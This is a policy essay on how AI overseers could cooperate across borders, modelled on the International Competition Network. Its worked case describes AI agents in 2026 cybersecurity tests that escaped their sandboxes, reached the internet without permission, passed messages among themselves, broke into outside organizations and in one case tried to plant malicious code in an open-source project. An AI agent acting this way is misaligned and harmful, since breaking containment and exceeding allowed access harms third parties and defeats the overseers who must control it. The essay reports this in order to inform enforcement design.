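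Opponents had different reasons. Several developing countries had already told the working group in May 2003 that they saw no consensus for negotiations, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *Developing Countries Stress Lack Of Consensus On Competition Issue in WTO*, a report on a campaign group's website. Many had no competition law or only a new one. They worried about the cost of enforcing one, and about a non-discrimination rule that might stop them from favoring local companies. American antitrust officials did not want trade panels to second-guess their decisions. Competition also became a bargaining chip in a dispute over farm subsidies. The EU offered to drop competition from the agenda near the end of the Cancún meeting, but the talks collapsed anyway. Because the WTO required consensus, any of its nearly 150 members could block an agreement.

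### How the International Competition Network works

Competition authorities had begun organizing among themselves before Cancún. In 2000 an advisory committee to the US Justice Department proposed a separate forum for competition officials, and in October 2001 authorities from 14 jurisdictions founded the International Competition Network (ICN). They also had an urgent problem with merger filings. *Surveying the Surveys* (Anderson and Culliford, 2021) describes how a merger boom in the late 1990s coincided with a rush of new merger laws, each with its own rules on what companies had to report and when. Some authorities received many filings about deals that had little to do with their countries.

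The ICN has no treaty, and authorities join voluntarily. It has 142 member authorities from 130 jurisdictions, according to its plan for its third decade (ICN). Five working groups cover cartels, mergers, the conduct of dominant companies, how to run an authority, and advocacy for competition. The European Commission's *ICN* explains that the groups work mainly through conference calls and email, with occasional workshops, and present their work for adoption at an annual conference. Outside advisers, many of them private lawyers and academics, take part. The 25th conference took place in Manila in May 2026, according to the ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026).

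The network's best-known products are its recommended practices. A working group surveys what members do and why, writes down a practice where they agree, and encourages everyone to adopt it. Under the practices on merger filings, for example, a country should review a deal only if the deal has a real connection to that country. Companies should be able to file before they sign a binding contract, and a country that makes companies wait for approval should not set a deadline for filing. These last two practices make it easier for companies to file everywhere at about the same time.

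The ICN also writes standard forms, including a model confidentiality waiver. In a 2012 questionnaire, the waiver tied with the recommended practice on coordinating merger reviews for first place among the ICN's cooperation products. Twenty-one authorities rated each "highly useful".

### What the network changed

Members quickly began to revise their merger rules. *Implementation of the Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures* (Coppola, 2005) reported that 22% of members had made or planned revisions by the 2004 conference in Seoul, and 54% by the Bonn conference a year later. Russia's authority used the recommended practices to persuade legislators that the law had to change. Brazil's filing test had been subjective, and one company could meet it alone. In its reform of 2011 and 2012, Brazil replaced it with a revenue test that covers two parties (Askin, 2013,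 *Merger Review Convergence and Implementation*).

Plans are not reforms, but later surveys suggest that many members followed through. Anderson and Culliford compare answers from 2007 and 2016:

| Practice | Members following it in 2007 | In 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds require a substantial local connection | 69% | 91% |
| Companies can file before signing a binding agreement | 57% | 81% |
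| No filing deadline where companies must wait for approval | 59% | 81% |
| Companies can discuss a deal with officials before filing | 70% | 86% |
| Thresholds use objective figures, such as sales | 66% | 70% |

These figures somewhat overstate how closely members followed the recommendations, because authorities graded themselves. In 2016, 38% said that a buyer's local business alone could trigger a filing, even if the company it was buying had no sales or assets in the country. That is hard to reconcile with the 91% that claimed to require a local connection. The two surveys also covered different groups, with 57 members in 2007 and 80 jurisdictions in 2016. No respondent in 2016 followed every practice, and conformity ranged from 34% to 95%. Germany and Austria have since moved away from the recommendations by adding thresholds based partly on the price of a deal.

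Some countries would have reformed their laws without the ICN, but the network probably contributed, since 65% of the authorities in the 2016 survey had used the practices to review their own rules. An authority can endorse a practice quickly, but its parliament may take years to adopt it. The obstacles that authorities named most often in the survey were the cost and difficulty of changing legislation and of winning outside support.

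The network had less effect on casework. In 2013, after twelve years of conferences and guidance, the ICN concluded that "only a relatively small number of agencies participate regularly in international enforcement cooperation". Cooperation had increased by the 2019 survey, but coordinating the details of a case was still uncommon. Members valued the personal contacts they made through the ICN, and some said these had helped in specific cases. An official is more likely to call a foreign colleague after working with that person on a project, though no survey can measure how many cases began that way.

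### China and the ICN

China's competition authority, SAMR, has stayed outside the ICN. In April 2019 the ICN adopted a non-binding framework on fair procedures that was also open to non-members. Reorg's *Urgent need to strengthen international competition rules, SAMR official says* reports that the United States and the EU tried to persuade SAMR to join 72 other authorities in the framework, but it had so far declined. Two practitioners guessed that the reason was Taiwan's membership of the ICN. MLex's *China 'actively considering' joining ICN, other global due-process frameworks* (2019) reports that a senior Chinese official said that May that China was "actively considering" joining the network itself.

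China's competition authority, SAMR, does not appear to have joined the framework run by the International Competition Network (ICN). China is not on the framework's January 2023 list of participants (ICN (2023)). Hong Kong's separate authority has belonged to the ICN itself since 2013. SAMR prefers bilateral arrangements, such as a memorandum with Russia for 2026 and 2027 (MLex's *China, Russia sign 2026-27 antitrust cooperation memorandum*).

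The ICN has managed without China because its members can still talk to SAMR about individual mergers. Chinese membership would probably not have saved Qualcomm's purchase of NXP from the trade dispute. But many global mergers need Chinese approval, so a common practice on timing among members does not cover one of the reviews most likely to delay a deal.

### Can networks of officials govern?

Scholars disagree about how much such networks can do. In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that they already govern across borders, with regulators, judges and legislators dealing directly with their foreign counterparts. These officials exchange information, help one another enforce the law and gradually adopt similar rules, while remaining answerable to institutions at home. Officials who meet repeatedly also care what their colleagues think of them,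 which gives them a reason to keep promises that no court can enforce.

The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier disputed this in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), which examines the ICN along with networks of banking and securities regulators. Regulators answer first to their own governments and face pressure from their own industries. If a common rule would benefit one country at another's expense, each regulator will defend its own country's interest. An informal network can neither compensate the losing country nor punish one that breaks its commitments.

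The Basel accord of 1988 supports both of them. Banking supervisors from a small group of rich countries agreed on how much capital international banks must hold, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard without a treaty. But the United States and the UK had first made their own deal. Other countries then had reason to fear that if they stayed out, their banks would lose access to New York and London. Officials spread the rule through a network, but market power helped determine its content.

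The ICN's record also fits Verdier's argument about the limits of such networks. Clearer filing rules required little sacrifice from any country, and members adopted many of them. The network could offer nothing comparable when the US government threatened the EU with tariffs over its fines on Google. Slaughter is still right that much useful work lies outside such conflicts.

Most AI overseers want warnings about dangerous incidents, but the duty to send them would fall mainly on the United States and China, because most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese. Those two countries would have more reason to accept this duty if the network also warned them about attacks on their own hospitals and banks.

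Another objection is that there may be too many forums. Taladay and Ryu-Naya (2022), in *International Competition Cooperation*, support joint work on cases but are wary of governments designing laws together. They fear an "overlapping web of not-quite-aligned approaches" that would cause the conflicts cooperation is supposed to prevent. Even on cartels, which everyone condemns, Americans and most Europeans disagree about sending executives to prison, and competition officials cannot settle that among themselves. Both writers are lawyers who have represented large technology platforms, though they have also acted against some.

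Their warning applies to AI, where forums are multiplying. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the same month 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. If each body wrote its own definition of a serious incident, a developer could have to file several different reports about one break-in. A new network should therefore start from an existing reporting form.

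### The AI institutes' network

AI testing bodies have had their own network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the network's priorities.

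The British announcement presents better measurement as a way to build public trust in AI. The American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), is more political. It states that the US federal testing center takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the center will keep advocating for US interests.

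The network's work so far resembles that of the ICN's early working groups. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarizes the eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They could not yet agree on how much information to share when a published method might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

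The network completed its first guide to best practice later in the year, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. On the open question of what to share, Canada's institute proposed that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or ways to defeat safeguards. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

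Unlike the ICN's members, most of this network's members do not enforce the law. Only the EU's representative, the AI Office, can issue binding orders to frontier AI developers. South Korea's institute is a research body, although the ministry behind it can investigate and fine companies. The other eight members test, study or advise. The network can make test results more reliable, but nobody is required to act on them.

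### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's assessment, published in November 2026, gives a rough idea of how much countries have built beyond such meetings. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, using laws, official announcements and other public documents up to August 31, 2026. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

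More than half of the 24 countries had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had them for exchanging warnings and cases across borders and holding joint exercises, and the same was true for cross-border enforcement. Eight of the countries belong to the AI institutes' network, so at least one member fell short on each of these last two indicators.

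A low enforcement score does not show which form of cooperation is missing, because the indicator covers joint investigations and decisions against foreign companies as well as mutual recognition of certificates and ways to resolve disputes. The researchers also counted an arrangement as absent if they found no evidence of it in their listed sources. They chose the 24 countries partly because public information was available, and they caution against applying the results to other countries.

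The assessment was Chinese-led and covered China. But the World Internet Conference published no national ranking, and its main result is plausible. Competition authorities also joined international forums long before most of them worked together on cases.

### Designing an enforcement network

Turning the institutes' network into one for enforcement would probably damage it. The American center joined to develop voluntary standards, and developers that now let the institutes test their models might refuse if every result went to regulators. A separate enforcement network could ask the institutes for technical advice without interfering in their testing.

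**Members.** The core should consist of bodies that can investigate developers or give them orders. It could begin with the AI Office, South Korea's science ministry and California's Attorney General, and add New York's new office in 2027. Australia could join once it has a law to enforce. The FTC and the data protection authorities of Italy and South Korea would also be useful because they already have powers over AI companies. Four or five members would be enough to start, since the ICN began with 14 jurisdictions.

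An informal network would avoid some of the legal problems of a treaty. The European Commission already takes part in the International Competition Network, and sharing contacts and methods does not bind the EU to anything. California would also face less legal risk if it promised nothing to a foreign government, although the US Justice Department might still object.

Warnings should also reach countries outside the core, because an agent can break into computers in a country with no AI law. Any country should be able to register a contact point, such as its national cybersecurity center, without joining the core. These contacts would receive warnings but not case files.

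**Tasks and first products.** The network should begin with documents that its members can use immediately. Four of them have antitrust precedents:

| Product | Antitrust precedent | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of powers | The ICN's charts of information-sharing rules for cartel cases | What each overseer may demand, order and share, and whom to call at night |
| Incident notice | Notices under the 1991 EU-US agreement | One page on the model, the time, the countries affected and how to limit the damage, using the OECD's terms where possible |
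| Model waiver | The ICN's merger waiver of 2005 | A short form for discussing which logs each overseer holds, and a longer one for exchanging them |
| Recommended practice on timing | The ICN's practices on merger filings | How soon to warn an affected country, and what to send later |

The directory should come first, because it requires no agreement on policy and would show who can act. The practice on timing would be the hardest to adopt, since some members would have to change their laws to follow it. Willing members should be able to adopt each document without waiting for the other members, so that no single member can block it, as any country could at the WTO.

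The network should leave fines, market access and decisions on individual models to its members, because Verdier's objection is strongest on those subjects.

Members do most of the work of the International Competition Network (ICN) and name a lack of resources as the main limit on their participation. The shortage would be worse for AI overseers, which have even fewer people to spare. A secretariat of three or four people could maintain the directory, draft forms and organize exercises, and would cost little if members lent the staff.

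The secretariat could not also run an emergency desk. Staffing one around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before counting vacation. National cybersecurity centers often have such desks already. The secretariat could send them practice warnings every few months and publish how long each took to reply.

Exercises would also make the network's results easier to check than the ICN's early results were. Anderson and Culliford recommend surveying members every three to five years, but AI overseers should survey theirs every year. They should ask members whether they follow the recommended practices and also count the warnings sent and answered.

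### Whether China should be inside

China should be in the group that shares warnings. An agent built on a Chinese open-weight model could cause damage anywhere, and Chinese hospitals and banks are equally exposed to American agents. Without China, the network would miss warnings about incidents that began there.

The core group, however, would probably get more done without China for now. Its members would discuss investigations and, with waivers, exchange company documents. Few American developers would sign a waiver that sent their incident logs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Chinese developers would be just as wary of sharing theirs with the US government. China's AI rules also protect political control, so other members could end up helping to enforce censorship. Disputes over distillation and chips would soon reach the agenda. The group should still publish its forms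 and recommended practices so that Chinese officials can use them.

Taiwan's membership need not prevent the exchange of warnings. The Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team, a regional network of cybersecurity teams, has members from both mainland China and Taiwan and holds an annual exercise. Its members are technical teams, so joining does not require governments to settle Taiwan's status. The World Internet Conference's report recommends cross-border contact points with deadlines for responding. The report is not a statement of the Chinese government's position, but overseers could take up the proposal by inviting China's national cybersecurity team to the first practice warning.

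## A worked case: the 2026 AI agent breaches

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments and broken into outside organizations. American states, the British government and the European Commission responded, but under different laws and over more than four months. If they had investigated jointly, some antitrust methods would have helped, but others would have required powers they lacked.

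### The breaches

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Starting on July 10, its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19. The company connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything, according to *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle.

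OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realize how significant this was, and testing resumed.

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other online services.

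OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began this review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. It notified the three organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

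OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three more breaches within three days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape at about the same time. This is good evidence that a quick warning helps even companies that the original agent never touched.

### What the authorities did

The UK's AI Security Institute found the same problem in its own work. On August 4 it announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. Pinsent Masons reports that in the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no real-world harm but treated the matter as a serious security incident. It also changed its test procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as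 AI risk shifts* (2026). A system for sharing warnings should therefore cover government testers as well as developers.

In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In the United States, the states acted first. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also demanded that it stop the tests until it could run them responsibly. Alabama, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

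California opened its own investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state also alleges public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta, California's attorney general, had said in September that his staff were "looking very closely" at Anthropic too.

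SB 53 played little part at the start. An official from California's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Only one category of reportable incident does not require actual harm. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think it unclear whether the hack fitted this definition, and they consider the last condition the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

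Investigators would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use.

The US government's response is harder to establish. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders urged the administration to open an independent investigation. The only sign of such an investigation is the September report, from an anonymous official, that the FTC was examining both companies.

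The EU's AI Office used its formal powers last. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on October 9 that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. On October 14, according to Constantin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". OpenAI and Anthropic both received them. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the Act's research exemption.

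The 15 American states are the clearest example of authorities acting together. It is not clear how far European, British and American officials coordinated.

### Rerunning the case as a joint investigation

Suppose the EU, the UK and California had agreed on July 21 to investigate together. The AI Office would act for the EU. California would act for the United States, since it has shown it is willing to use its powers.

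The UK would need more than one body, because the AI Security Institute cannot compel anyone. The CMA, which also enforces consumer law, could examine whether a developer had misled British customers about its safeguards. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The data protection authority could demand information if the agents had reached personal data.

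| Step | Possible under present law | Needs the developer's consent | Needs new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The AI Office examines models on sale in the EU. California examines companies based there. The CMA examines misleading claims. | Answers to British questions about safety in testing | A clear EU rule on models that never leave testing; any British rule on safe testing |
| Notice | Each authority tells the others that it has opened a case and why | Passing on confidential details that the developer volunteered | A duty on developers to warn every affected country |
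| Lead | The authorities agree informally who does what | Nothing, though a cooperative developer saves time | A transfer of the whole case that binds the others |
| Waiver | The authorities ask for one and offer a standard form | The waiver itself | Exchange without consent by California or the UK. The EU needs only a confidentiality arrangement. |
| Evidence | The AI Office and California each demand logs and documents | The British institute's access to logs and unreleased models | A British right of access; a power for the AI Office to search offices |
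| Remedy | The AI Office makes commitments binding. California seeks a settlement or court order. | One containment plan and one monitor for all three | A British power to order safer testing |

The AI Office should begin with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models that Anthropic sells in Europe, because its authority over them is clearest. Evidence about the research model could then help show how well OpenAI's controls worked in general. Criminal hacking laws would be a poor fit in any of the three places, because they generally punish people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI found that nobody had directed its agents to break in.

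Each authority could then lead on a different task. California would secure the evidence, since it is closest to the staff and records. The British institute would check whether the companies' new test environments kept agents inside. The AI Office would negotiate the remedy, since it can make commitments binding without first going to court.

The waiver depends heavily on timing. According to Deccan Chronicle, OpenAI offered early on to give its technical report to the relevant government authorities, and it published the full report on August 26. It would have lost little by consenting to let authorities discuss that document. But OpenAI did not release the underlying logs when a member of Congress asked for them, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). Since California sued, the company has had even more reason to keep copies from spreading. The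 authorities would therefore have had to ask for the waiver in July or August, and to be honest that the evidence might support penalties.

Without a waiver, California could not easily help the others. State law protects confidential business records that officials obtain by subpoena, and its exceptions are written for American prosecutors. The FTC, however, can share confidential evidence with foreign agencies and collect new evidence for them in consumer deception cases under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. The CMA would probably qualify for this help because it enforces consumer law. The AI Office might not, because the AI Act's duties concern safety more than deception. So the FTC could send evidence across the Atlantic without the developer's consent in a case about misleading claims, but probably not in one about poor containment. The law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews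 it.

The authorities could have based a remedy on the companies' own promises. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its agents. Anthropic has promised continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on outside testing firms. The authorities could have combined these promises into one set of commitments, with deadlines and a test for each.

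The authorities could also have shared a monitor. OpenAI arranged for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved, and they published their findings on the same day as the company's report. In a joint case, the authorities would approve the investigators and receive the same unredacted report.

### When delay does the most harm

The next table sets the actual dates beside what a joint investigation could have done.

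| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the three authorities could have done | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16–19 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI's agents were still attacking its own network. | Ask every frontier AI developer to check its running tests | **Most harmful.** The agents were still active. |
| July 20–27 | OpenAI identified its agents. Anthropic found its own breaches and told the organizations. | Warn every affected country within a day; demand that the companies keep all logs | **Most harmful.** Victims could not protect themselves. |
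| July 28–August 15 | Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI. The British institute disclosed its own incidents. | Divide the tasks; obtain waivers; agree on one list of questions | High. Memories fade and companies prepare for lawsuits. |
| August 16–September 30 | OpenAI published its report. Alabama and California issued subpoenas. | Collect the logs; test the new containment measures | Moderate. Unsafe tests might resume. |
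| October | The AI Office's information requests became public. | Make the containment plan binding; appoint the monitor | Moderate. The companies' promises were still voluntary. |
| November and December | California sued. Bloomberg reported that EU proceedings were near. | Decide on fines | Low, if the evidence is safe |

The early steps are the most urgent and need the least legal power. Anyone can ask developers to review their own tests without a statute. The powers of the AI Office and California matter mainly from August onwards. A better law on fines would not have helped the organization that one of Anthropic's agents entered in April, which learned of it about three months later at the earliest.

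The AI Office could not have sent binding requests in July because its enforcement powers began only on August 2. But another 68 days passed before Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone out. The office spent part of that time on the companies' voluntary documents. An overseer can reasonably ask informally first, but it should set a deadline of a week or two when it suspects that agents may escape again.

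### Three fines for one breach

A joint investigation can still end in three separate fines. If three authorities each fined a hypothetical developer 3% of its €50 billion worldwide turnover, each fine would be €1.5 billion. Together they would total €4.5 billion, or 9% of turnover, for a single failure.

Competition authorities limit this kind of overlap by basing fines on sales in their own territory. In a cartel case, the European Commission starts with up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the affected product in the European Economic Area and multiplies that by the number of years the cartel lasted. The familiar 10% of worldwide turnover is only a cap on the fine. The CMA starts with British sales, and fines under the American sentencing guidelines are based on the affected American commerce.

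Suppose the developer earns €10 billion in the EU, €2.5 billion in the UK and €20 billion in the United States. If each authority fines it 3% of local sales, the fines are €300 million, €75 million and €600 million, or €975 million in total. Even if more countries did the same, the total could not exceed €1.5 billion, or 3% of worldwide turnover, as long as each sale counted only once.

The Commission kept to this principle even in the marine hose case, where the cartel members had divided up the world's customers, so a company's European sales were a poor measure of its role. The Commission calculated each company's share of worldwide sales but applied that share only to the total sales in Europe.

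Authorities follow this practice by choice. In *Archer Daniels Midland* (2006), a case about an animal feed additive cartel, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to deduct fines the company had already paid in the United States and Canada.

Local sales are a much worse basis for fining a security breach than for fining a cartel. A cartel overcharges different buyers in each country, so each authority can punish a separate part of the harm. But poor containment is one failure in one laboratory, and three authorities that fined it would be punishing the same mistake. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had no sales. The victims need not be customers either, so a country where an agent shut down a hospital might collect almost nothing if few people there subscribed to the developer's products. When an agent enters a platform with users around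 the world, dozens of countries can claim that the harm occurred on their territory.

The authorities could instead agree on a total and divide it according to where the affected systems were. If the total were €1.5 billion and the logs showed that half of the systems were in the United States, 40% in the EU and 10% in the UK, the shares would be €750 million, €600 million and €150 million. But a test server would count as much as a hospital database, and the authorities would have to share the logs to count the systems.

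Dividing the case by conduct would be more practical. California could punish misleading statements, the AI Office poor risk management, and the British data protection authority any loss of personal data. Each would then consider the others' penalties when setting its own. Authorities have coordinated large penalties in this way outside competition law. In 2020 Airbus settled bribery investigations by France, the UK and the United States for about €3.6 billion in total, with France receiving the largest share.

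The overlap is currently smaller than the example suggests, because of the three, only the AI Office can impose a fine based on turnover for breaking AI safety rules. The risk will grow if other governments copy the EU's percentage without agreeing on how to combine fines.

### Signs that coordination is failing

An overseer that learns of an incident from the news probably wasn't warned when it should have been. Overseers repeatedly learned of incidents this way in 2026. The 15 attorneys general based their letter on facts "already in the public record", and California's emergency office had received no mandatory report. Each overseer could record how and when it first heard of every serious incident. If overseers still usually hear first from the press after a year of cooperation, the system of notices is not working.

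Repeated requests for the same evidence are another sign. Between August and October, OpenAI faced subpoenas from Alabama and California, questions from the AI Office, and a request from Congress for a detailed timeline (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Some repetition is unavoidable because each authority has to prove a different violation. It becomes a failure when authorities ask for the same logs in different formats and with different deadlines, or when none of them notices that the company gave inconsistent answers. A shared list of questions would prevent much of this, and the authorities could draw one up without exchanging confidential information.

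The authorities should also agree on a date after which each will go ahead alone. Otherwise, the AI Office could wait for California's evidence while California waits to see what the Commission orders, and the developer may continue its tests under controls that nobody has checked.

Contradictory orders are the most serious sign, because the developer has to choose whom to disobey. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. An overseer worried about theft might want the company to delete the model. But the 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, and the model is probably the most important evidence. Before ordering a developer to destroy anything, an overseer should ask its counterparts whether they need it.
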